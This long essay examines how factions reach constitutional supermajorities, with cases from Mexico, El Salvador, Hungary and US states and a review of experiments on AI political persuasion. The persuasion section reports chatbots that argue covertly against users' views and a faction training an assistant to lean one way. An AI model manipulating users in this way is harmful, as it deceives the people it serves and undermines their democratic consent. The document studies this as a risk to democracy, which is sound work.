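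The coalition consisted of Morena, the left-wing party of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and two smaller allies, the Labor Party and the Green Party. The Center for U.S.-Mexican Studies' *Democratic Integrity* (2024) reports that the coalition won 54.7 per cent of all votes in the June election, or 58.4 per cent of those that counted towards proportional seats. It received 73 per cent of the seats in the lower house. Under the constitution, no party's share of seats may exceed its share of votes by more than eight points, but the electoral authorities applied this cap to each party separately. The allies had run joint candidates and could divide the winners among themselves so that no party exceeded its limit. If the cap had applied to the coalition as a whole, it would have had at most 66.4 per cent, or 332 of the 500 seats, two short of the 334 it needed.

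The coalition won 83 of the 128 Senate seats. Two senators from a party that had just lost its registration joined, leaving the coalition one short of the 86 it needed. An opposition senator, Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez, voted for the amendment, and it passed by 86 to 41. Mexico News Daily's *Senate approves AMLO's judicial reform to overhaul Mexico's judiciary* reported suspicions of a deal to drop criminal charges against Yunes and two relatives. His party's leader in the Senate said that opposition lawmakers had reported bribes and blackmail, according to CNN (2024).

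One senator, Daniel Barreda of the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano, was absent. He was in the state of Campeche because his father had been detained, as Heraldo USA's *Judicial Reform Approved in Mexico* (2024) reported. Because the rule counts only members present, his absence lowered the requirement from 86 votes to 85, which the coalition already had. Either the defection or the absence alone would have been enough. Under Hungary's rule, which counts all members, the absence would not have helped the government.

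The states were supposed to provide a separate check. Eleven legislatures ratified within hours and 18 within a day, one more than the 17 required, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico's judicial reform bill approved by 18 state legislatures*. Morena controlled 24 of the 32 legislatures. Mexico's state legislatures have a long record of approving whatever Congress sends them, partly because legislators could not stand for immediate re-election until a reform in 2014, so their next job depended on the party. Seventeen consents given in a day are much closer to a single consent than to the independent decisions assumed in the arithmetic.

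The coalition then used the same route to protect its changes. On 30 October 2024 the lower house voted by 340 to 133 to bar legal challenges to constitutional amendments, as Mexico News Daily's *Congress passes reform blocking court review of constitutional changes* reported. Enough states had ratified by the next day, and the bar covered cases already before the courts, according to International IDEA's *'Constitutional supremacy' amendment is adopted* (2024). The following week, seven of the eleven Supreme Court justices voted to strike down parts of the judicial amendment, one short of the eight votes needed.

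AI played no reported part in any of this, but a better campaign or list of persuadable senators could plausibly close very small gaps like the coalition's.

Independent resistance later came from inside the coalition. In 2026 López Obrador's successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, proposed an electoral reform that would have cut parties' public funding and changed how they win proportional seats. Her party's two allies voted against it, and on 11 March it received 259 votes to 234, far short of the required two thirds. Saavedra Herrera argues that the veto had moved from the opposition to the junior partners, although the only reform they blocked outright was the one that threatened their own seats and money. Six days after the vote, the government sent Congress a bill without those parts, and most of it passed. Sheinbaum plans to present the electoral reform again after the 2027 elections, according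 to Olivares Alonso and Hernández (2026), in *Sheinbaum Says She Will Present Her Electoral Reform Proposal Again*. Allies with something to lose are a real check, but a faction that knows what each ally fears can leave it out of the bill.

### What a waiting period is for

The judicial amendment also suggests that delay could improve the quality of amendments. Turnout at the first judicial election, in 2025, was about 13 per cent, and many voters followed printed lists that groups within the coalition had handed out. In 2026 Congress amended the constitution again to postpone the second election by a year and change how candidates reach the ballot. A few months of public argument might have revealed some of these problems before the first amendment passed.

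Delay also gives opponents time to organise. In March 1972 the US Congress sent the states the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. Thirty states had ratified it by the end of 1973. A conservative campaign then formed to oppose it in the remaining legislatures, and only five more states ratified before the deadline, leaving it three short of the number needed. The amendment had majority support in national polls, so in this case delay helped a determined minority.

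Some countries require only a delay between votes. Italy's two chambers must each vote twice, at least three months apart. Georgia planned a similar double vote, which the Venice Commission called "probably the best option at this stage", according to The Messenger, a Georgian newspaper. The commission regards a single two-thirds vote as insufficient and recommends adding either a second vote after a delay or a decision by another body. A three-month pause gives panic time to fade, but the same legislators vote both times, so the pause only delays a faction that has captured them.

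An intervening election lets voters replace the legislators who first approved an amendment. Sweden requires two parliamentary decisions with an election in between, as The Local reported in 2010, when the country last revised its constitution extensively. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands have similar rules. Norway also bars new proposals in the last year of a parliamentary term, so voters have roughly a year to hear about an amendment before they choose the parliament that will decide on it. Finland waives the intervening election if five sixths of the votes cast declare an amendment urgent.

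If a faction has a 30 per cent chance of winning two thirds of the seats at any election, and elections are independent, it has a 9 per cent chance of doing so twice in a row. But a faction already in office has advantages. If holding two thirds once raises its chance of winning them again to 60 per cent, its chance of winning them twice in a row is 18 per cent. One advantage of office is the power to change electoral law, as Hungary shows. A rule requiring an intervening election would have delayed Fidesz's new constitution from 2011 until after the 2014 election. But Fidesz could have used the two thirds it already had to change the electoral law before then, and it did win two thirds again. A waiting rule is therefore weak if it covers the constitution but not electoral law.

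### Whether the faction gains more from waiting

A faction with a lead in AI will keep improving its AI during the wait, so delay might help it more than its opponents. Suppose the faction's AI is twice as capable as theirs by some measure. If both sides' AI doubles in capability every six months, the ratio stays at two to one throughout the wait. If the faction's doubles every four months instead, the ratio is four to one after a year and eight to one after two. These rates are invented, but they show that the effect of delay depends on whether the lead is growing, and a waiting period by itself does not slow that growth.

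Delay helps opponents most when the text cannot change during the wait and the danger is hidden in it. Once opponents have caught up with the AI that drafted the text, they can explain every clause, so a growing lead does little to help the faction hide what the text does. Persuasion is more of a contest, because a faction with a better model may undo its opponents' work. If the faction's plan is open and it needs only to win people over, extra time could easily work in its favour.

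The faction can also use the waiting period to gain other kinds of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a country or company at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for instance by using its influence to shape regulation. A governing faction might pass an ordinary statute restricting its rivals' access to AI while the amendment is pending. A waiting rule would protect more if it also froze electoral law and the rules on access to AI until the final vote, although a government would object that it may need to respond to real security threats before the next election.

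Some minimum wait is still worth keeping as AI improves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that legal rules could become much less stable once AI agents can draft and argue faster than any human. A fixed interval limits how fast a constitution can change, however quickly a faction drafts. It does not limit how many amendments a faction submits at once, and opponents with less computing power could struggle to examine two hundred of them. A cap on the number under consideration would deal with that.

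Long waits also carry risks. If AI speeds up technological change, a country may need to amend its constitution quickly, perhaps to control AI itself, and a four-year wait could leave it defenceless against the faction that the rule was meant to stop. An exception like Finland's is a reasonable compromise where many parties share the seats, but a party that holds nine tenths of them can use the exception whenever it likes.

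### How El Salvador removed its second legislature

El Salvador had such a parliament in 2024. Under Article 248 of its constitution, one legislature had to adopt an amendment by simple majority and the next had to ratify it by two thirds. According to *With a Stroke of the Pen, Bukele Rewrites Constitution* (Gressier, 2025), the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the first vote must come at least six months before a legislature's term ends, with time for public comment and an election before ratification.

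Nuevas Ideas, President Nayib Bukele's party, won 54 of the 60 seats in February 2024. On 29 April, days before its term ended, the outgoing assembly voted to change Article 248 itself. Gressier notes that neither Bukele nor the party had told voters about this during the campaign. The new assembly ratified the change on 29 January 2025 with 57 votes. Two legislatures had approved it, as the text required, but voters had elected the second before anyone proposed the change, so the delay did not serve its purpose of letting them weigh in at an election.

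The new rule lets a single legislature adopt and ratify an amendment with the votes of three quarters of its members, according to International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024). This raised the threshold from 40 votes to 45, and the ruling party, Nuevas Ideas, said that the change made the constitution more rigid. But the party had nine more votes than it needed, and it no longer had to face an election between the two approvals. Amnesty International objected in *Ratification of the constitutional reform deepens the risk of human rights abuses* that the change removed the time for deliberation and public participation.

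On 31 July 2025 the assembly used the new procedure to allow indefinite presidential re-election. It adopted and ratified the amendments by 57 votes to three, in three hours and forty-seven minutes (Olmedo, *From Term Limits to No Limits*, 2025). The amendments also extended the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of presidential elections. A transitional clause cut Bukele's current term from five years to three, so that presidential, legislative and municipal elections would coincide in 2027 (International IDEA, *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election*, 2025). Holding these elections on the same day removes another source of independence, because a single surge of support can now decide every office. Article 248 still forbade changes to the rules on re-election, but in 2021 the assembly had replaced the judges who might have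 enforced it.

Under the old procedure, the assembly could have proposed re-election before the 2027 legislative election, and the next assembly could have ratified it in time for the presidential election due in 2029. The third term was therefore possible without the shortcut, which spared the party an election in which everyone knew that ratification was at stake.

Bukele might well have won that election. He took nearly 85 per cent of the valid votes in 2024 and remains very popular, largely because of a steep fall in murders. He defends the amendments by saying that 90 per cent of developed countries allow indefinite re-election of their head of government (Associated Press, *El Salvador's ruling party clears the way for Bukele's 3rd term*, 2026). That comparison leaves out how easily a parliament can dismiss a prime minister. Support is also hard to measure in El Salvador, and consent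 counts for less when people think it may be dangerous to refuse. Olmedo cites figures showing that 67.3 per cent of people had some or a lot of confidence in the president, while 57.9 per cent thought they could face negative consequences for expressing critical opinions.

### Whether an amendment rule should be able to amend itself

Several Salvadoran constitutional experts argue that Article 248 could not lawfully be used to change itself. Legal philosophers have long debated whether a rule can authorize its own amendment. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought this was contradictory, because the new rule takes its validity from the old rule but also repeals it. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that there is no contradiction if the old rule governs until the change and the new one governs after it, and most countries act as if he was right.

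If a constitution protects presidential term limits with a demanding procedure, but the procedure itself is easier to change, a faction can first weaken the procedure and then remove the limits. Spain's constitution has a gap of this kind. Changes to its most protected parts need two thirds of both chambers, an election, two thirds again and a referendum. But the article that sets out this procedure is not on its own list of protected parts, so lawyers have long debated whether an ordinary amendment, which usually needs only three fifths of each chamber, could remove that article.

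One answer is to forbid any change to the amendment rule. That would have made the Salvadoran vote plainly unlawful, but it would also preserve bad rules forever, and people who cannot change a rule lawfully may bypass it, as the Philadelphia convention did with the unanimity rule in 1787. Other countries make at least part of the amendment rule especially hard to change. South Africa requires three quarters of the National Assembly to change the constitution's founding values or the three-quarters requirement itself, though two thirds can change the two-thirds rule that covers most other provisions. Canada requires all ten provinces to agree to any change in its amending procedures.

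Delay can also protect the amendment procedure itself. A constitution could keep any change to it from taking effect until after the next election, so that those who loosen the procedure cannot be sure of being the first to use it. This matters most where one party dominates. A three-quarters requirement for changing Article 248 would not have slowed a party with nine tenths of the seats, but a wait until the next election would have kept the old procedure in force until 2027.

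## Whether AI can persuade a supermajority of voters

Well over 100,000 people have taken part in experiments on political persuasion by AI. In some of these, a single conversation changed enough minds that a faction that starts with half the country's support could reach two thirds. But when researchers gave people a persuasive chatbot for everyday use, it hardly changed their opinions over eight weeks.

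### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These points measure agreement and do not translate directly into votes, since someone who moves from 20 to 45 may still vote no.

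Preferences between candidates can be harder to shift. In 2025 David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for one side in a real election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, in samples of 1,530 and 2,118 people. The American conversations lasted about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The pro-Harris effect was small, but about four times that of political advertisements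 tested in 2016 and 2020.

AI has also become more persuasive than campaign advertising in direct comparisons. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) then tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, a short video raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with AI raised it by 20.3.

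Even the best human persuaders do worse than AI in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. Professional canvassers moved it by 5.9 points less than AI.

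In the same experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. The AI result is well above the one third of opponents that the faction needs. But it includes any people who would have changed sides without being persuaded, and the debaters had picked positions they expected to argue well.

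### How far a better model helps

AI's lead over the debaters came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. After the researchers coached the debaters and held AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. The number of checkable claims AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A faction would still gain a great deal from AI that argues only as well as a champion debater, because the faction could run millions of copies.

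But a larger model is only slightly more persuasive. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it personal information about the listener never added more than one point.

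These results weaken the case that the faction with the largest model would win a contest of persuasion. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a listener's mind most, then used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. An opposition party could use the same method, but it would need data on what changes people's minds. The researchers trained their predictor on 56,283 conversations, and a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people every day could collect far more.

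More persuasive setups were also less accurate. The most persuasive ones made inaccurate claims 29.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent on average. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones. Listeners are poor at detecting the falsehoods. In the debating experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

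Warning people may not help much either. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested how AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories and found no detectable loss of effect when participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Removing the facts did weaken the effect, with only 5.7 per cent of people who had leaned towards a conspiracy theory ending up leaning against it, compared with 16.5 per cent in the ordinary version. This matters for whether a persuaded supermajority has consented. Voters' change of mind looks like ordinary agreement if they know what a chatbot is for and its claims are true, but not if almost a third of the claims are false and they can't tell which.

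### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

A faction can also gain votes by getting people who already agree with it to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

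The increase in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while changes of opinion came mainly from those who did not. The methods that changed opinions most were no better than others at producing signatures. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change minds but the weakest of eight methods for getting people to sign, increasing signatures by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the methods did best, with an increase of 23.7 points.

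Mobilising supporters helps a faction much less when it needs two thirds of the vote than when it needs a majority. Suppose an amendment has equal numbers of supporters and opponents, and 60 per cent of each group normally vote in a referendum. If AI raised turnout among supporters to 80 per cent, the amendment would get 57 per cent of the vote. Even if every supporter voted, it would get only 62.5 per cent. A faction that started with 60 per cent support could reach two thirds if its turnout rose from 60 to 80 per cent. But a 20-point rise would be enormous, and voting takes more effort than signing a petition at the end of a survey.

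### Getting people into the conversation

Political persuasion has two steps, which Chen and colleagues call receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that people receive the message by paying them to talk to the AI. To see how many people would talk to a chatbot outside such an experiment, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, which is fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The vote estimate allows for the effect fading from about 13 points immediately after the conversation to about 5 points five weeks later.

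A faction that controlled a popular chatbot could reach its users without advertisements. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' views. They built one with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 participants entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

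| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support on a yes-or-no version of the question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. The shift of 1 percentage point was too small to distinguish from zero, and the true figure could plausibly be as high as 3.7 points.

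The main reason for the gap is that people rarely talked about anything related to basic income. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the stealth group never encountered it. Exposure would have been even lower without intervention. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered an argument, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Elections come up even less often in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its model Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

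People who did encounter the arguments still moved by only about 0.068 standard deviations, so the number of people reached does not explain the whole gap. They also received much less argument, with about 54 words about basic income per conversation in the stealth group compared with 212 in the open one. Weak models are an unlikely explanation, because the same two models moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when participants in a separate survey had to discuss basic income with them.

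Arguing harder would have made the campaign easier to notice. Even with so little persuasion, the stealth group was somewhat more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

### The sum for two thirds

The open conversation gives a rough idea of what a faction would need. To rise from 50 per cent to two thirds, it would have to gain about 17 points. If each conversation is worth 21 points, about four in five voters would need to have one, which in the United States means more than 200 million conversations. Chen and colleagues estimated that a paid conversation on a survey platform costs about $2.39, so the total would be around $500 million. American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in 2024, according to Bailey and Torres, so money would not be the main obstacle.

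The calculation depends on many assumptions, most of which favour the faction. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and leaves the others the same.

| Assumption | A more cautious version | Support the faction reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation is worth 21 points with any voter | It is worth 21 points only with opponents | 58% |
| The vote follows immediately | It comes five weeks later, and 13 points have become 5 | 56% |
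| The vote follows immediately | It comes five to ten months later, and 12.9 points have become 1.9 | 52% |
| Rivals do not reply | They hold half as many conversations, with equal effect | 58% |
| Four voters in five agree to talk | Fewer than one in a hundred do, as with the Meta advertisement | 50% |

The first assumption matters because a faction can't gain the votes of people who already support it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against the existing view of every participant who didn't begin neutral. Even if all of a faction's opponents held a conversation, a gain of 21 points among them would raise its support from 50 per cent to only about 60. In the debating experiments, AI persuaded 48 per cent of opponents. At that rate, conversations with four fifths of opponents would bring the faction to 69 per cent. Whether one conversation each would be enough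 therefore depends on which experiment is the better guide, and nobody has tested how much a second or a tenth conversation would add.

The figures for fading in the third row come from the debating experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later. Fading is a serious problem for a faction that has to win two elections a year or more apart. It matters much less where one chamber can amend the constitution alone, because voters who change their minds a month after an election cannot take back the seats.

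The effect of the choice of issue is harder to quantify. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views about it, and they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Many constitutional amendments are obscure too, so a change to how a country appoints its judges might at first be as easy to win support for as basic income. But a supermajority rule gives opponents a reason to publicise the amendment, and people will then start to judge it by which party proposed it. Where voters elect legislators but don't vote on the amendment itself, the faction also has to change which parties people support. The American election experiment is a better guide to that, and it found much smaller effects.

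The paid setting probably also exaggerates the effect. People who sign up for surveys are used to reading what they are given, and Chen and colleagues found their paid participants more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. A rich faction could also pay voters, perhaps offering $20 each where the researchers offered $1. Conversations with 200 million people would then cost $4 billion, which a leading AI company could afford. Nobody knows how many people would accept, or how being paid to listen would affect their view of the party.

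Persuasion does not necessarily have to supply all 17 points. Where the electoral system gives the largest party a big seat bonus, a gain of two or three points in votes could be enough.

### Feeds, assistants and years of exposure

Every experiment described so far lasted weeks at most, apart from follow-up surveys, and left participants free to get information elsewhere. A faction with a decisive AI advantage might control the assistant that most people use for work, school and news. Besides instructing it to argue for one policy, the faction could train the model to lean the same way on every subject, choose which sources it searches, and have it prompt users to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues think outsiders could detect such bias by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, and that users who noticed it would leave. But a government that decides which assistants may operate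 could leave users with no alternative.

Social media feeds offer a way around the exposure problem because users don't have to agree to a conversation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to see either posts chosen by its algorithm or posts in chronological order. Those who moved to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. They also began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Bocconi University notes that an earlier experiment, during the 2020 election, found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The X result suggests one possible reason,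 which is that an algorithm's earlier effects persist after it is turned off.

The experiment on X found no effect on which party people identified with. Political identity may take much longer to change than the several weeks studied, according to the University of St.Gallen. The result is mildly reassuring about a short campaign, but it is little evidence of how a faction could change party identification by controlling a feed for a decade.

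The closest evidence on long exposure comes from a newspaper boycott. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, by Foos and Bischof, examines Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, where people boycotted *The Sun* for thirty years because of its reporting on the Hillsborough stadium disaster. *The Sun* was Britain's most important Eurosceptic tabloid. An early version of the study, quoted by The New European, estimated that the boycott had reduced Euroscepticism there by about 11 percentage points. That is a large effect for a single newspaper in a country with many others, but it is less than the 17 points in the sum. An assistant that people consult several times a day could have more influence than a tabloid.

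Another large gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments had two opposed AI systems compete for the same voters over months, so they don't show how far the effects would cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have equally good AI, power might pass to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. An opposition party could find that its supplier's model helps it campaign on taxes but won't generate criticism of an amendment.

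Future models will probably be more persuasive, but it is hard to say by how much. The 2025 experiments suggested that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points. That estimate came from models available by May 2025 and does not account for better training. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, their reading speed may limit the effect. But AI might also persuade in other ways, such as by becoming a trusted companion over several years. The experiments tested only text conversations with a chatbot that people had known for a few weeks at most.

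In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future and worries more about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. For amendments, the two dangers are connected, because a faction that wants to weaken the courts may not need to persuade voters that its proposal is good if they have already stopped trusting judges.

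People who think high thresholds will hold should change their minds if a popular assistant or feed moved votes on a well-known, disputed amendment by 10 points or more for at least a year, while the other side campaigned with its own AI. People who fear mass persuasion should change theirs if an assistant trained to favour one side, used every day for several years by people with no good alternative, moved votes by only a point or two. No researcher could ethically run either experiment on a real electorate. But governments and companies sometimes make an assistant available in one region and not in its neighbour. Comparing votes on both sides of the border, much as Foos and Bischof compared Merseyside with other places, could provide an answer.

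## How many votes a two-thirds majority of seats takes

A faction that gains two or three percentage points of the vote may gain far more in seats. Parliaments amend constitutions by a vote of legislators, and most electoral systems give the largest party a larger share of seats than of votes. At each of Hungary's last five elections, this bonus was between 14 and 22 points and lifted the winner above two thirds of the seats.

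### Where a seat bonus comes from

The gap between a party's share of the vote and its share of seats usually comes mainly from single-member districts, where only the candidate with the most votes is elected. A party that gets just over half the vote in two thirds of the districts, and nothing elsewhere, wins two thirds of the seats with about a third of the national vote. If its opponents split evenly between two candidates in each district, it needs only about 22 per cent. No real party's support is distributed this efficiently, but whoever draws the boundaries can bring it closer by packing opposing voters into a few districts, which they win overwhelmingly, and spreading the rest too thinly to win anywhere.

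An entry threshold, the minimum share of the vote a party needs to enter parliament, adds to the bonus because the parties that pass it divide up the seats the others would have won. Turkey had a 10 per cent threshold in 2002. Parties with about 45 per cent of the vote between them missed it, and with 34 per cent of the vote the AK Party won 363 of 550 seats, four short of two thirds.

An invented country shows how these rules combine. Its legislature has 150 seats, 100 from single-member districts of 1,000 voters each and 50 from national party lists. Each voter chooses the same party in both contests. Party A has 45 per cent of the vote, B has 30 and C has 19. Two small parties have 3 per cent each, which is below the 5 per cent threshold.

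| Number of districts | A | B | C | Small parties | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52% | 23% | 19% | 6% | A |
| 40 | 42% | 30% | 22% | 6% | A |
| 20 | 37% | 44% | 13% | 6% | B |

A wins 80 districts. To compensate the losers, the country adds votes for defeated candidates to their parties' list totals, which gives A 52,400 votes, B 51,200 and C 38,000. Under the D'Hondt method, a common way of turning votes into whole seats, A gets 19 of the 50 list seats, bringing its total to 99, one seat short of a two-thirds majority.

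Suppose the country also compensates winners, by adding each winning candidate's margin over the runner-up to their party's list total. A gains 16,400 votes and B gains 1,400. A's list seats rise to 22 and its total seats to 102, so it can amend the constitution with 45 per cent of the vote. If the country had allocated every seat in proportion to votes, with no electoral threshold, A would have 68 seats.

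Division among A's opponents matters even more. If B and C had run joint candidates and kept all their voters, A would have won only 40 districts and fallen short of two thirds even if it had won every list seat.

### Hungary's five supermajorities

| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Seats | Share of seats | Seats to spare above two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% | 5 |
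| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% | 0 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 133 of 199 | 67% | 0 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 135 of 199 | 68% | 2 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 71% | 8 |

Tisza won 55 per cent of the vote in the districts, so accounts of its share in the 2026 election differ slightly. Sadurski puts it at 54 per cent and calls the result a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz had the same share and the main opposition alliance won 28 per cent of the seats with 37 per cent of the vote.

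Fidesz won its first supermajority under rules it had not written. The electoral system dated from the talks that ended communist rule. The Electoral Reform Society, a British group that campaigns for proportional voting, describes it as a compromise between communists who wanted single-member districts and an opposition that came to favour a mixed system. It had 176 district seats with a second round of voting, 152 regional list seats and 58 seats to compensate parties that had won less than their share. A party with a big national lead could already win a much larger share of the seats than of the votes.

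The 2011 electoral law increased that tendency. It cut parliament to 199 seats and raised the share elected in districts from 46 to 53 per cent. It abolished the second round, which had allowed opponents of the leading candidate to unite after seeing the first result, and introduced compensation for winners, as in the invented country. It also redrew the districts, and critics in parliament pointed out that right-leaning ones had on average five or six thousand fewer voters.

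Compensation for winners gave Fidesz six extra seats in 2014 and five in both 2018 and 2022. With the same votes but without those seats, it would have had 127, 128 and 130 seats, short of the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. A rough calculation from the national totals suggests that the rule gave Tisza about six seats in 2026, so Tisza would have narrowly kept its supermajority without it.

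A divided opposition also helped Fidesz. *The 2014 Hungarian parliamentary elections, or how to craft a constitutional majority* (Mudde, 2014) reports that Fidesz won 96 of the 106 districts that year, with the far-right party Jobbik second in 41 of them and a left-wing alliance second in most of the others. These two groups would never have agreed on joint candidates. In 2020 Fidesz raised the number of districts a party must contest to run a national list from 27 to 71, which made it harder for opposition parties to cooperate in the districts while keeping separate lists. Six opposition parties united behind one list in 2022 but still lost heavily. In 2026 most small parties stood aside, and voters who wanted Orbán gone had one obvious choice.

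### What Tisza has promised

In July 2026 Tisza's legal chief, Márton Melléthei-Barna, said the party would create a more proportional system with a good chance of preventing any one party from winning two thirds of the seats. Tüske (2026), in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*, reports that he criticised compensation for winners and the rules on postal votes, and wanted future constitutional changes to require agreement between several parties. The new electoral law would come a year and a half to two years after the new constitution, and voters would probably have to confirm the constitution in a referendum.

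The promise has since weakened. Magyar said in September that both laws would pass by 2030 (Ancsy, 2026, *Magyar Péter*), but by November he would not rule out future two-thirds majorities (Sereg, 2026, *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit*). The National Election Office had made more than a hundred proposals, but they mainly concerned how to run elections and did not address proportionality. The European Parliament's rapporteur on Hungary wanted faster reform.

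The timetable is a concern because it could give Tisza a respectable reason to keep the electoral system that favours it. If the new constitution takes until late 2027 and the electoral law another two years, the law will come a few months before the election due in spring 2030. The Venice Commission advises against changing the basic electoral rules in the year before a vote.

### American state legislatures

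In the United States, a seat bonus in a state legislature can affect the federal constitution, because state legislatures ratify amendments. Most can do so with a simple majority in each chamber, so a party doesn't need a supermajority of seats. In Wisconsin's 2018 election, Democratic candidates for the State Assembly won 53 per cent of the vote, but Republicans took 63 of the 99 seats under a map they had drawn. Republicans left many Democratic districts uncontested, which exaggerates the gap between votes and seats. The Democratic governor elected the same day could veto ordinary bills but could not have vetoed a ratification.

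Wisconsin Republicans drew a new map after the 2020 census, and in 2022 they won two thirds of the State Senate under it, although the Democratic governor was re-elected. After the state's supreme court struck that map down, Republicans kept both chambers in 2024, but with only 54 of 99 Assembly seats and 18 of 33 Senate seats. In Illinois, Democrats benefit from a map they drew themselves. They hold about two thirds of both chambers, though Kamala Harris won 54 per cent of the state's vote in 2024. Illinois is also one of the few states that require a three-fifths vote to ratify a federal constitutional amendment, a rule that helped defeat the Equal Rights Amendment there.

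Drawing districts in one state affects only one of the 38 ratifications an amendment needs, so it is more useful for blocking an amendment, which takes only one chamber in each of 13 states.

### How few votes would have changed the result

In 2014 Fidesz won exactly the number of seats it needed for a two-thirds majority. Mudde attributes the last of these to Hungarian citizens living abroad, mainly in neighbouring countries, to whom Fidesz had given the vote. About 125,000 of them voted and 95.5 per cent chose Fidesz, which is some 119,000 votes for a single list seat. Far fewer votes could have deprived Fidesz of its two-thirds majority in a close district. In a district with 47,000 voters and a margin of one point, fewer than 250 people changing sides would have been enough.

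Fidesz lost two districts at by-elections in 2015, which left it with 131 members. In November 2016 it proposed a constitutional amendment against the resettlement of migrants, and the amendment failed with 131 votes, two short of a two-thirds majority.

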